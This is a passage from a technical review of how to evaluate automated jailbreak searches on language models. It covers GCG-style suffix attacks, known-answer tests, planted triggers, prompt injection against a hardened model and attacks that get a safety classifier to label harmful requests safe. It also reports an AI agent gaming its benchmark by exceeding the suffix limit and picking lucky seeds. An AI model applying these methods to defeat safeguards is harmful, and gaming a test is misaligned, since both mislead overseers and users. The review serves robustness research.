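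The starting text matters too. In the same experiment, starting from a prompt the model had written gave better results than starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) found a larger effect for jailbreaks on Gemma-3-12B, a bigger Google model, in their paper on *TROPT*, a software framework for running searches over text. They scored each finished suffix by how well it worked on 100 other harmful requests. Starting from a handwritten instruction instead of random tokens more than doubled the median score, but it also widened the spread between runs.

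Other results look much steadier. Tan and colleagues ran GCG ten times per prompt, and the success rate for the small Llama model, as judged by GPT-4o, averaged 39.9% with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. *SALSA* (2026) reports a 98.6% success rate with a standard deviation of 1.1 points over five seeds for an attack on Llama-2-13b-chat. That attack trains a generator to turn random numbers into suffixes. The researchers varied the random numbers but kept the generator fixed, so the standard deviation leaves out variation from training. The attack also almost always works on this model, while the question of how much a failure means arises where attacks usually fail.

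Runs with nearly the same overall success rate can break different requests, so a small standard deviation in that rate does not show that the runs agree. If each of 100 requests had an independent 40% chance of being broken in any run, the overall rate would have a standard deviation of only about 5 points, yet ten runs together would break about 99 requests. If every run broke the same 40 requests and never the other 60, the rate would not vary at all, and ten runs would break only 40. A steady rate therefore does not show whether a request that resisted one run would also resist further runs. To distinguish these cases, a paper has to report which requests each run broke, or how many were broken by at least one run.

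### Whether more computation stops helping

The second condition is that extra computation achieves less and less, as it did for PGD on CIFAR-10. Checking this for a jailbreak search requires tracking the loss as well as the success rate, because the success rate can stay at zero for a long time while the search makes progress. If the loss falls from 9 to 4, the probability of the target string rises from about 0.01% to 1.8%, but the model would still almost always begin its response some other way, and the recorded success rate would still be close to zero.

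*Snare* (2026) reports such a result for a defence called TrapSuffix, tested against GCG attacks adapted to it, with budgets of 1,000 to 4,000 steps. The average loss kept falling gradually as the budget grew, but the success rate was 0.0% at every budget. The paper infers that a larger budget alone is not enough to get past the defence. The data support this up to 4,000 steps, eight times the standard number, but the loss had not levelled off, so the experiment does not show where a longer search would have ended. The defence also works partly by keeping the loss high over long runs. This hinders the search much as gradient masking hinders PGD, and a defence can do it without removing any adversarial prompts.

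GCG needed much more than its standard settings in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024), which attacked models trained never to write the word "purple". To find suffixes easily, the researchers used 100 to 300 tokens and up to 3,000 steps, and sometimes they had to start from text they had found by hand. A standard run with 20 tokens and 500 steps would probably have made these models look more robust than they were. Even the best existing methods can be improved. In *Claudini* (2026), search algorithms written by AI agents reached about a tenth of the loss of the best tuned method.

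The amount of search therefore varies a lot between papers that use GCG. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) used suffixes of 10 tokens and 128 candidates per step. Tan and colleagues used 100 candidates and 200 steps to reduce computation, for a total of 20,000 trials per run, about 8% of the standard number.

### Fourteen search methods with equal computation

Most papers that introduce a new search method compare it with older ones on their own choice of models, settings and objectives. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran 14 methods under the same conditions. They attacked four open models (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-26B) with the same 15 harmful requests and three random seeds per request. Each method searched for a 20-token suffix, starting from random tokens if it needed a starting text, and could use at most 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, roughly as many as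 one original GCG run uses. They ranked the methods by the lowest loss each reached for every combination of model, request and seed, and averaged the ranks over all 180 combinations.

| Method | How it chooses which swaps to test | Approximate mean rank out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| PAL | As GCG, with small changes to the sampling of candidates | 3 |
| MAC | As GCG, but also carrying over gradients from earlier steps | 3.5 |
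| GCG | From a shortlist based on the current gradient | 4.5 |
| RAL | As PAL, with random numbers in place of the gradient | 5 |

In Ben-Tov and Sharif's statistical test, two methods differ reliably if their mean ranks are more than 1.48 apart. PAL was reliably better than GCG, but MAC was not. GCG and RAL were about level. HotFlip, which follows the gradient without checking the actual loss of any candidate, came last and was reliably worse than every other method. They also combined PAL and MAC in a few lines of code. The combination had the best mean rank of all, though it was not reliably better than either.

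RAL tests 32 random swaps at each step and keeps the best, without using gradients. Plain guessing, such as the RandomToken baseline in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, draws a whole new suffix every time, so earlier trials do not help later ones. If RAL does about as well as GCG, then much of GCG's strength must come from testing many swaps and keeping the good ones, and the gradient adds less than one might expect. The gradient probably adds something, because PAL does reliably better than RAL, but PAL also tests four times as many candidates per step, so the gradient may not explain the whole gap. This fits what Cardoso and colleagues found when they checked the ranking swap by swap.

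The ranking of the methods was fairly stable across budgets. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared the rankings at smaller budgets with the full-budget ranking using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Budget (arithmetic operations) | Correlation with the order at 3 × 10¹⁷ |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 0.98 |
| 3 × 10¹⁶ | 0.91 |
| 10¹⁶ | 0.58 |

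PAL came first and HotFlip last at every budget. Ranking the methods by how harmful a trained classifier judged the model's answers gave a similar order (a correlation of 0.90). The order also held when the task was to make a planted text rank highly in a search engine (0.94). Within a single run, however, *AmpleGCG* (2024) found that a low-loss suffix can fail while one with a higher loss succeeds.

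These checks support relative claims, such as that PAL is a better choice than GCG for testing a defence. Ben-Tov and Sharif point out that common benchmarks still rely on older methods, which risks a false sense of security. The comparison does not show how close any method came to the lowest possible loss. If the best method reaches a loss of 0.5 on some request and the worst reaches 5, their ranks are the same whether the lowest possible loss is 0.49 or 0.001. The ranks can also stay the same across budgets while every method is still improving.

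A loss that has stopped falling also does not show that a search is near the minimum. Two of the methods, BEAST and AdvDecoding, build the suffix one token at a time, choosing among tokens to which a language model assigns high probability. They quickly reached a low loss and then levelled off, while PAL, RAL and MAC went on to lower losses. BEAST and AdvDecoding stop by design once the suffix has 20 tokens, having used less than a tenth of the budget. Someone who ran only BEAST would see a finished search, with no sign that a lower loss was possible.

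Ben-Tov and Sharif did not tune the benchmark's 14 methods for each model, so a method that ranks low might do better with other settings. The benchmark also omits some published methods.

### Blending tokens and rounding back

Gradients work better on continuous inputs, so some researchers have tried to make text continuous. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) lets each position in the suffix hold a mixture of tokens, such as 60% of one and 40% of another, and gives the model the same mixture of their embeddings. PGD can adjust these weights gradually, and after every step it moves them back to values that are at least zero and add up to 1 at each position. Replacing a discrete problem with a continuous one in this way is called a relaxation.

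An attacker cannot send a mixture of tokens to a chatbot, so the method must turn mixtures back into text. After each step, it takes the token with the largest weight at every position and measures the loss of the resulting text. It also pushes the weights towards a few tokens, to reduce the difference between the mixture and its rounded version. But if a position holds 40% of one token, 35% of another and 25% of a third, the gradient describes the loss near that mixture, and the loss with the first token alone may be quite different.

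Geisler and colleagues compared their relaxation, PGD, with GCG and an earlier relaxation, GBDA, on Vicuna-7B. After 60 seconds per prompt, PGD had succeeded on 87% of prompts, GCG on 83% and GBDA on 40%. They counted successes by matching text patterns, and they ran PGD on 25 prompts in parallel and divided the time among them. They also tuned PGD and GBDA on half of the 100 test prompts, with Vicuna as the target. The 4-point gap between PGD and GCG is therefore weak evidence that PGD is stronger, but the experiment does show that a relaxation can compete with a discrete search.

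Relaxing the choice of tokens did not make the search for text as reliable as PGD usually is. On one prompt for another model, Falcon, the method narrowed the options at each position from about 65,000 tokens to about 10, which still leaves about 10²⁰ combinations across 20 positions. Geisler and colleagues report that finding a better text sometimes takes many steps, and that effective text seems much harder to find than effective mixtures. Ben-Tov and Sharif's later comparison did not include this PGD method, but the two relaxation methods it tested, GBDA and PEZ, did worse than most of the others.

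In principle, a relaxation could also help prove robustness. Every ordinary text is a mixture with a weight of 1 on a single token at each position, so if the lowest loss over all mixtures were high, no text of the same length could have a lower one. But PGD only returns the lowest loss it found, which may not be the lowest over all mixtures. A mixture with a low loss also does not show that any text has a low loss.

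### Why larger models seem harder to break

An evaluator who does not know how close a search came cannot tell whether a low success rate is due to the model or the search. Tan and colleagues ran GCG on three open models with very different parameter counts. They report the following success rates on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, with GPT-4o as the judge and ten seeds per prompt.

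| Model | Parameters | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 62.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 39.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | 4.0% |

Tan and colleagues write that larger models are more robust to such attacks, probably because their loss has a more complicated shape, which makes deep minima harder to find. This explanation weakens the conclusion, because if the minima exist and GCG does not reach them, the larger model may be just as breakable, though harder to search.

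Under the formula ASR = d × (1 − R), a 4% success rate is equally consistent with 4% of requests being breakable and GCG always finding the way, or with every request being breakable and GCG finding the way once in 25 tries. With only 20,000 trials per run, the second possibility is hard to rule out. The models also came from three companies that used different safety training, so the trend across model sizes might have little to do with size.

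Larger models can be more vulnerable to attacks that work through the meaning of a prompt. *Turning Logic Against Itself* (2025) tested a jailbreak that relies on a model's ability to reason about contrasting questions. It compared larger and smaller models from the same families, such as Llama-3.1 70B and 8B. The attack succeeded more often on the larger models, by about 8 to 12 percentage points on average, depending on the set of requests. The paper attributes this to their better instruction-following. Larger models could still be more robust against meaningless suffixes in particular. But if the threat model allows any text, a low success rate for GCG is weak evidence that they are robust.

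Repeating the experiment with ten times as many trials would be a partial check. If the success rate on GPT-OSS-20B rose steeply, the search was at least part of the reason for the low rate. If it stayed at 4%, both explanations would remain possible, because a search that cannot find a jailbreak in 20,000 trials may not find one in 200,000 either.

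## Tests in which an adversarial prompt is known to exist

When a search jailbreaks a model on only 4% of requests, an evaluator can test the search itself with a known-answer test, which runs the same search on problems known to have a solution. If the search fails on one of these problems, robustness cannot explain the failure, because a working input exists. The share of these problems that the search solves measures its detection power, at least for problems of that kind.

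### Planting an adversarial example in an image classifier

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) introduces a known-answer test for defences of image classifiers. The paper compares a robustness claim to a mathematical proof, which a reader can reject by pointing to a faulty line without showing that the theorem is false. Similarly, an attack that fails the test gives no reason to believe that a defence is robust, even if nobody has broken the defence.

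The last layer of a typical classifier turns features, which are numbers computed by the earlier layers, into labels. The test keeps the earlier layers and builds a new last layer for each test image:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the image, some from well inside the region the attacker may use and at least one from its edge.
2. Train a new last layer to give the inner copies one label and the edge copies another.
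3. Check that it separates them perfectly, and skip the image if it doesn't. If it does, every edge copy is an adversarial example within the limit.
4. Run the original attack on the new classifier and record whether it finds any image with the second label.

The new classifier behaves much like the defended one because most of the network is the same, but it certainly has an adversarial example. Zimmermann and colleagues also try a similar number of random changes on it. If random changes succeed about as often as the attack, the test is too easy to be evidence of the attack's strength.

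They applied this test to thirteen published defences, all of which other attacks have since broken, and set the pass mark at 95%. The original attacks on eleven of the thirteen failed. One defence had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, but the attack behind that figure found the planted example only 4% of the time. At that detection power, a failed attack raises a 50% belief in robustness to 51%. The researchers traced the weakness to a bug that let parts of the network change during the attack. They fixed it and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The attack then got a perfect score on the test, and the defence's robust accuracy fell to 1% or less.

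Another defence included a detector meant to reject adversarial images. For such defences, Zimmermann and colleagues run the test twice. In one version the attack must find an adversarial example that the detector accepts, and in the other it must find one that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector might pass one version by luck but should not pass both. The original attack scored 26% and 63% on the two versions. A new attack that took the detector into account scored 99% and cut the defence's robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

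Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack tried to move the classifier away from the label it had predicted rather than from the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test could not reveal this flaw because its new classifier is always right on the original image. In the other, random changes alone succeeded more than 75% of the time, so almost any attack would have passed.

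The opposite error also occurred, with four attacks breaking their defences but scoring below 95% on the test. These low scores matter little for judging the defences, since a successful attack is enough to show that a defence can be broken, but they suggest that even better attacks may exist.

The tester chooses how hard the planted example is to find. Zimmermann and colleagues compared three attacks on one defence, whose robust accuracy was 32.32% under PGD, 8.16% under Auto-PGD and 0.71% under FAB. As they made the planted example harder to find, PGD and Auto-PGD found it less often, while FAB always found it. But a test can be so hard that an attack good enough for the real defence fails it. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack nearly always succeeds, then checking that the attack still does much better than random changes.

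They present passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy attack, because a defence's real adversarial examples may be harder to find than the planted one. Their sample also contains no defence that withstood attack, so it cannot show how the test behaves when a defence is robust.

### Brute force against GPT-2

Carlini and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2023, after two older searches had mostly failed to make a chatbot write toxic phrases. The searches were GBDA, a relaxation, and ARCA, which uses gradients to replace one token at a time. With the attacker's tokens placed after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, a small model without safety training, and 61% of the time on LLaMA, a model trained to chat but not to refuse. It succeeded 8% of the time on Vicuna, which had been through safety training. From these results alone,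 the safety training appears to have worked.

To find out whether it had, the group needed problems with known solutions. A language model's last layer offers no simple place to plant one, but text has an advantage over images: one can try very many short inputs one by one. They built the test as follows:

1. Take a passage from Wikipedia.
2. Put a short context in front of it and record which token the model writes next. Do this for every possible context of a given length, or for a million random ones if there are too many. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so there are already about 2.5 billion contexts of two tokens.
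3. Keep passages after which the model nearly always writes the same thing, but not quite always. After "Barack", for example, GPT-2 almost always writes "Obama". If an earlier part of the text opened a square bracket before the name, it may close the bracket instead.
4. Make the rarest token seen in step 2 the target.
5. Give the attack the passage and the target, and ask it for any context that makes the model write the target.

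The attack does not have to find the same context that brute force found. Any context that works counts, so a failure means that the attack missed at least one solution. Carlini and colleagues fixed the frequency of the target at one in a million and built eight sets of problems, in which the attacker controlled 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens. They also ran the attacks with two, five and ten times as many tokens as brute force had needed. These are the average pass rates:

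| Tokens the attacker may use | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many as brute force needed | 100% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 100% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 100% | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 100% | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Allowing ten times as many tokens roughly tripled both pass rates, but ARCA still failed more than two-thirds of the tests. Random guessing is a useful baseline. If one candidate in a million works, 256,000 random guesses, the number a standard GCG run tests, would find one about 23% of the time. A search that uses as much computation as GCG should do much better.

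Carlini and colleagues write that future attacks should "at a minimum, pass our tests to be considered reliable".

### How far the GPT-2 result reaches

The researchers used only GPT-2 because brute force on larger models would have taken too much computation. They argue that GPT-2 is easier to attack than a model with safety training, so an attack that fails on GPT-2 is unlikely to do well on a chatbot. However, an attack that succeeds on GPT-2 might still fail on a chatbot whose adversarial prompts are harder to find.

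The targets were ordinary tokens such as a closing bracket. These can expose a weak search, but GPT-2 was never trained to refuse anything, so the test does not show how safety training changes the search. A fixed passage also separated the attacker's text from the output. Carlini and colleagues point out that ARCA and GBDA were designed for easier tasks and largely succeed at them.

The test also includes only problems that brute force can solve. A million samples can find a working context if about one in a million works, but will almost certainly find none if only one in a trillion does. If a well-trained model's remaining jailbreaks are that rare, a search could pass the test and still miss them.

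ARCA's success rate depends heavily on the problem. On GPT-2 it succeeded 84% of the time with toxic phrases but only 11.1% of the time with rare tokens. Its detection power for toxic phrases on GPT-2 was therefore at least 84%. The known-answer test could not settle which figure applies to Vicuna, where ARCA succeeded 8% of the time. If ARCA finds 84% of the solutions there, about 10% of the targets were reachable, but if it finds 11.1%, about 72% were. A stronger attack could settle this.

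### GCG on Vicuna

Carlini and colleagues had conjectured that a better search could make a model with safety training produce harmful text. Within weeks, in July 2023, Zou and colleagues, including Carlini and Nasr, published GCG, which did so on Vicuna for 99 of 100 harmful requests. Their paper cites the earlier study's failed searches as evidence of how hard automatic attacks on text had been. GCG's targets differ from the toxic phrases that ARCA had attempted, so the two success rates are not directly comparable, but a gap this large leaves little doubt that the earlier searches were weak.

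GCG found prompts that made Vicuna write 88 of 100 harmful strings word for word. Because a prompt is known to exist for each of those 88, they can be used to test older methods' detection power, the share of strings with a working prompt for which a method finds one. AutoPrompt succeeded on 25 strings, so its detection power on this task was at most 28% (25/88), and that of GBDA and PEZ was zero. GCG's own detection power was at least 88%, since at most 100 strings had a working prompt.

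A high success rate is evidence that an attack is strong, but only for the model and targets tested. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on open models and tried them on commercial chatbots. The suffixes succeeded on up to 84% of requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but on only 2.1% of requests to Claude. The attack's 88% success rate on Vicuna is no evidence that it would have found most of the jailbreaks that existed for Claude.

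### Planted triggers

Another way to guarantee a solution is to train one into the model. The organisers of the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge did this with Pythia, a family of open language models. They fine-tuned each model on 100 target strings with ten triggers each, so that the model would write a target when it read any of that target's triggers. Entrants received all 100 targets, along with the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80 using at most two days of computation on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

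The organisers scored entries from 0 to 1 on how closely the model's output matched the target, and separately on recall, which is how closely the proposed triggers resembled the planted ones. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the three baseline methods, PEZ, GBDA and an older gradient method called UAT, scored between 0.03 and 0.056 on forcing the target, although ten working triggers existed for each string. This agrees with the GPT-2 test, though on a different model and with planted solutions.

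Better methods were much more successful at forcing the targets but hardly improved recall. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the top entries reached a recall of about 0.16. Randomly chosen sentences score about 0.14 because they share some words with the planted triggers by chance. The successful searches had found other texts that produced the same output.

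In a test of robustness, any text that produces the output counts as a success, so a search can do well on a planted problem without being able to find the planted trigger. The entrants succeeded because the models had many accidental triggers, and the same searches would probably have failed on a model that had only its planted ones. The measured detection power therefore depends as much on the number of solutions as on the quality of the search. A defence that removes most adversarial prompts, but not all of them, also makes the remaining ones harder to find.

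GCG also misses known solutions. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) used it, with several additions, to search for unnatural texts that have the same effect on a model as an ordinary prompt. It compared them by KL divergence, which is zero when two prompts lead to the same probabilities for every answer. The original prompt scores zero, so a solution with zero divergence always exists if the search can use as many tokens as the original. For some prompts, the search still ended far from zero.

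Adversarial prompts are also known for the models trained never to write "purple". *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* reports that GCG found suffixes that made these models write the word, though less often with its ordinary settings than with longer searches. One could measure a standard run against the suffixes that the longer searches found. On Llama-2-chat, even searches that started from handwritten text only got the model to write the word with odd capital letters. No adversarial prompt is known for that model, so the failure may be due to the model or to the search.

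### Ten random tokens

The most thorough known-answer test of current searches is in *Claudini* (March 2026, later revised). The task is to make a model write ten tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary, using an input of only fifteen tokens. Random tokens have no meaning that a search could exploit, so the task tests only how well the search optimises. An easy solution is to put the ten tokens in the input and use the other five to ask the model to repeat them.

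The researchers ran 33 methods published from 2019 to 2026 on this task, limiting each attack to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, about a third of an original GCG run. They removed parts that only help with jailbreaks, such as losses that discourage refusals, and warn that a method that ranks low here may still be a good jailbreak attack. They then used a tuning program to try 100 settings for each of the 25 best methods on Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba.

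They also gave AI agents access to all 33 methods and their results, and asked them to write better algorithms. The agents tested each new version and used the result to plan the next. In the main run, Claude Opus 4.6 ran 100 experiments, first against Qwen-2.5-7B, then against Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. On Qwen, the best algorithm's loss on the development targets was about a tenth of the best tuned method's.

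On new random targets, the gap was about eightfold on Qwen and varied widely between models. The table gives the mean loss of standard GCG, the lowest loss of any published method (tuned or not), and the lowest loss of any algorithm the Claude agent wrote.

| Model | Standard GCG | Best published method | Best AI-written algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.62 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.55 | 2.01 | 0.40 |
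| Gemma-7B | 5.04 | 2.44 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.78 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.15 | 3.05 | 3.97 |

On Gemma-2-2B, a published method with its original settings beat everything the agent wrote, and on Llama-2-7B, plain GCG did best after tuning. The best single published method averaged 2.51 over the five models, against 1.85 for the best single AI-written algorithm. The tenfold gap is therefore specific to Qwen, and the general advantage is closer to a quarter. The comparison also favours the agent somewhat, because it had worked with three of the models and the tuning program with only one.

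Unlike in the benchmark of 14 methods by Ben-Tov and Sharif, we know roughly how low the loss can go here. One agent, built on GPT-5.5, noticed the easy solution within eight attempts and put the target into the starting text. Its version reached a loss of 0.04 on new targets for Qwen, compared with 2.24 for the best published method and 7.62 for standard GCG on the same task. An evaluator who saw only the published methods level off around 2 could have concluded that these outputs were nearly impossible to elicit.

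The shortcut also shows that a search can pass a known-answer test by exploiting the test itself. The researchers excluded it from the main comparison because it relies on a feature of the task rather than improving the search. When they tried it on a real attack problem, it did worse than the tuned published methods. The Claude agent behaved similarly in another run. Once it had run out of real improvements, it began to lengthen the suffix beyond the limit, pick lucky random seeds and start from its own earlier solutions. These tricks lowered the loss on the development target but did not help on new targets. A search that passes a known-answer test therefore also needs checking on problems that its designer has not seen.

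### From random tokens to a filter and a hardened model

*Claudini* also measured whether AI-written algorithms find more real weaknesses. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that decides whether a message breaks a safety policy. An attack succeeds if the model labels a harmful request as safe. The agent developed its algorithms directly against this model, using a single harmful request. The researchers then tested the algorithms on 40 other requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per attack.

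The best published method succeeded on 19 of the 40 requests (48%), and the best AI-written one on 32 (80%). With so few requests the margins are wide, roughly 33% to 63% for the published method and 65% to 90% for the new one. The 80% came from the second of two independent runs of the agent. The first run produced a quite different algorithm that reached 75%, which makes a lucky result less likely. The researchers chose the version from each run with the highest success rate on the same 40 requests, so the 75% and 80% are probably a little high. An appendix still lists 40% for the algorithm that is listed at 75% in the main results.

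If the higher figure is right, at least 32 of the 40 requests had a working suffix. The best published method found one for at most 19 of those 32, so its detection power was at most 59%. The next two methods succeeded on 40% and 30% of all requests, so their detection power was at most 50% and 38%.

A low loss on one request was a poor guide to how well a search would do on others. On the single request used for development, the best published method reached a loss of 0.02, lower than the 0.13 of the algorithm that later succeeded 80% of the time. On the other 40 requests, the published method's loss was 0.91 and the algorithm's was 0.23.

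The other target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta hardened against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a document the model is processing. The researchers ran the attacks on 50 harmless instructions, each with a document containing the attacker's text, and counted a success when the model wrote one fixed word instead of following the user. Each attack could use up to 10¹⁸ operations, about as many as three runs of the original GCG. The best of the tuned published methods succeeded in 41 cases (82%), and the best AI-written algorithms succeeded in all 50. The agents had developed these algorithms on the random-token task, without access to this model or this kind of attack.

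Since all 50 cases turned out to have a solution, the published method's 82% success rate is also its detection power on them. An evaluator who ran only that method would have measured 18% robustness, all of it due to search failures. The threat model favored the attacker, though, because the researchers fed the model token IDs directly. Some suffixes would split into different tokens if typed as text, so they might not work in a real attack.

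The agents mostly combined published ideas and adjusted their settings. When the Claude agent started with only GCG and internet access, its best loss on Qwen was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full collection. Much of the attacks' strength therefore came from published ideas that nobody had combined. The cost was moderate, as each run used five A100 processors and the agent ran on a subscription of $200 or less. The researchers argue that a defence cannot be credibly called robust unless it has withstood such AI-written attacks, and they regard their results as a lower bound on what research agents can do.

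### Whether a current search would pass the GPT-2 test

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the 2023 test with GCG or any later method. A search that reliably finds a context that occurs once in a million would need to solve nearly all eight sets of problems, and there is no direct evidence that any current search can. The results on Vicuna make it likely that GCG would beat ARCA's 11.1% by a wide margin. The random-token results are evidence against this, since published methods stayed far from an easy solution there. Those results are reported as losses rather than as the share of targets that a model wrote exactly, so they can't be converted into a pass rate.

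A rerun would not take much compute. Testing a million contexts for one passage takes about four times as many model evaluations as a standard GCG run, and GPT-2 is very small by current standards. Brute force on a larger chatbot takes more compute per evaluation, but it needs no gradients, so it is easy to spread over many machines.

Passing such a test on GPT-2 would still be weak evidence that an attack can find jailbreaks in a defended chatbot. Zimmermann and colleagues stress that an attack's strength depends on the defence it faces, so their test changes only the last layer of the network being tested. No equally clean test exists yet for language models. Fine-tuning can plant a trigger in the defended model itself, but it changes the whole model, and the planted weakness may be easier or harder for the search to find than those left by the developers' own training.

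## Why the quantity being minimised is only a stand-in for a harmful answer

In a known-answer test, a search succeeds if it makes the model write particular tokens, so the loss directly measures success. A jailbreak search also lowers the loss on particular tokens, but it succeeds only if the model gives a harmful answer. A search could therefore pass every known-answer test and still miss jailbreaks because it was minimising the wrong quantity.

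### From a wrong label to a harmful answer

For an image classifier, a high enough loss guarantees a misclassification. CIFAR-10 has ten labels. If the correct one has a probability below 10%, the other nine share more than 90%, so at least one of them is more probable than the correct label. A cross-entropy loss above 2.30 therefore always means a successful attack. A loss below 0.69 always means a failed one, because the correct label then has more than half the probability. Between these values, the result depends on how the wrong labels share the rest. Croce and Hein's ratio loss separates successes from failures in those cases too, since it is positive only when the classifier picks a wrong label.

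Language models have no simple test for whether an attack has produced a harmful answer. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out that the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length and that people disagree about which ones are harmful. They add that some answers fall between refusal and harm, such as one that agrees to help but is wrong.

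*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) writes the attacker's real goal as finding a suffix for which a judge, given the model's answer, returns 1. A judge that returns only 0 or 1 gives a search nothing to follow until it has already succeeded. GCG and most of its successors therefore minimise the token-forcing loss instead:

L(x′) = −log p(y₁, …, y_T | x′) = −[log p(y₁ | x′) + log p(y₂ | x′, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x′, y₁, …, y_{T−1})].

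Here x′ is the whole prompt including the suffix, and y₁ to y_T are the T tokens of the target string. Each term is the log probability that the model writes the next target token, given the prompt and the target tokens before it. If the tokens of a three-token target have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the model begins its answer with the target 36% of the time, and the loss is 1.02. The loss does not depend on anything the model writes after token T.

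Averaging the per-token losses instead of adding them can also hide an unlikely first token. Suppose the first of twenty target tokens has a probability of 1% and each of the others 99%. The average loss is only 0.24, but the model begins its response with the target less than 1% of the time. *Don't Say No* (2024) calls this token shift, and suggests it is the main reason a low average loss can go with a low success rate. If the first token begins a refusal, the rest of the target never appears.

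### Why a perfect optimiser could still fail

Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, write down what an attacker would minimise if computation were no obstacle:

−log Σ p(y | x′), summed over every answer y that the judge would count as harmful.

This "oracle" objective is impractical because there are far too many harmful answers to add up. The token-forcing loss uses a different sum, over every answer that begins with the target string, whether or not it is harmful. The probability of a harmful answer splits accordingly:

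P(harmful) = P(target) × P(harmful | target) + P(other opening) × P(harmful | other opening).

The search tries only to raise P(target). Suppose it must choose between two prompts. After prompt A, the model begins with the target 90% of the time, but it gives a harmful answer in only 5% of those cases and never after any other opening. After prompt B, the model begins with the target once in a thousand times, but 60% of its other answers are harmful. Prompt A has a loss of 0.11 and a 4.5% chance of a harmful answer, while prompt B has a loss of 6.9 and a 60% chance. A perfect optimiser would return prompt A, and an evaluator who tested it would probably record a failure.

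Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, argue that even an "all-powerful" optimiser could minimise the token-forcing loss without producing a harmful answer. They call an objective consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack, and the token-forcing loss is not consistent. In one of their examples, a suffix gave Gemma 1.1 7B a more than 60% chance of beginning its answer with the target text, yet the model completed the answer harmlessly.

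### Low loss without harm, and harm without low loss

Zhu and colleagues ran 800 GCG attacks on Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 and labelled the answers by hand. About 90% of the attacks failed on each model. Llama-2 mostly refused outright, while Gemma-2 rarely did and instead began with the target and then stopped, added a refusal, or went off the subject. One model, asked how to plant a bomb on a plane, agreed and then explained how to choose and water seeds. Attacks that reached a lower loss produced fewer outright refusals but more of these empty or evasive answers, so the failure rate stayed above 80%.

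They also wrote the target into the start of the model's answer, which makes the loss zero without any search. Outright refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher than under GCG. This is as close as an experiment can come to a perfect optimiser, although a suffix might also affect what the model writes after the target.

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examined more than a thousand GCG suffixes for Gemma 2. Many made harmful answers more likely even when the researchers had already supplied the agreeing opening. Two suffixes with the same loss can therefore differ in how harmful the rest of the answer is, and the search does not favour the more harmful one.

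The opposite error, a working prompt with a high loss, is harder to count because searches discard such prompts. Geisler and colleagues followed one attack on Llama 3 8B that scored whole answers. By step 17 the model's most likely answer was harmful, and the loss on the usual target then rose again. They also found answers that began with a refusal but then gave the requested information. *GCG Attack On A Diffusion LLM* (2026) tested an attack on a model that does not write its answer strictly from left to right. In one set of prompts, the only successful one had the third-worst loss.

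Other comparisons suggest that loss is informative about success mainly when it is high. *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (2024) plotted the two for suffixes used to attack Vicuna-13B. A high loss usually meant failure, but at low losses successful and failed suffixes overlapped. That experiment counted successes by matching keywords, a crude measure. *Don't Say No* compared 50 suffixes from the last step of a search, and the one with the lowest loss did not have the highest success rate. An evaluator who tests only the lowest-loss suffix, as is common, may discard a better one from the same run.

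### Replacing the target string

The usual target begins "Sure, here is", which is also an unnatural opening for some models. Llama-3 often begins with "Here" and rarely with "Sure". When Zhu and colleagues removed "Sure" from the target, GCG reached lower losses, and its success rates were the same or slightly higher. *Iterative Self-Tuning LLMs for Enhanced Jailbreaking Capabilities* (2024) likewise found the usual opening very unlikely for Llama 3, and adjusted the target to match how each model tends to respond.

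Zhu and colleagues then chose a target for each model and request. They generated candidate openings with models that do not refuse, and favoured those that the attacked model was already fairly likely to write and that it usually followed with a complete harmful answer. They ran GCG with both kinds of target and with suffixes of 20 and 40 tokens. These are the success rates, averaged over four runs:

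| Model | Usual target, 20 tokens | Usual target, 40 tokens | Chosen target, 20 tokens | Chosen target, 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 13.0% | 26.1% | 24.0% | 38.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.8% | 16.4% | 54.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8% | 16.5% | 45.0% | 53.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.2% | 9.5% | 42.0% | 51.0% |

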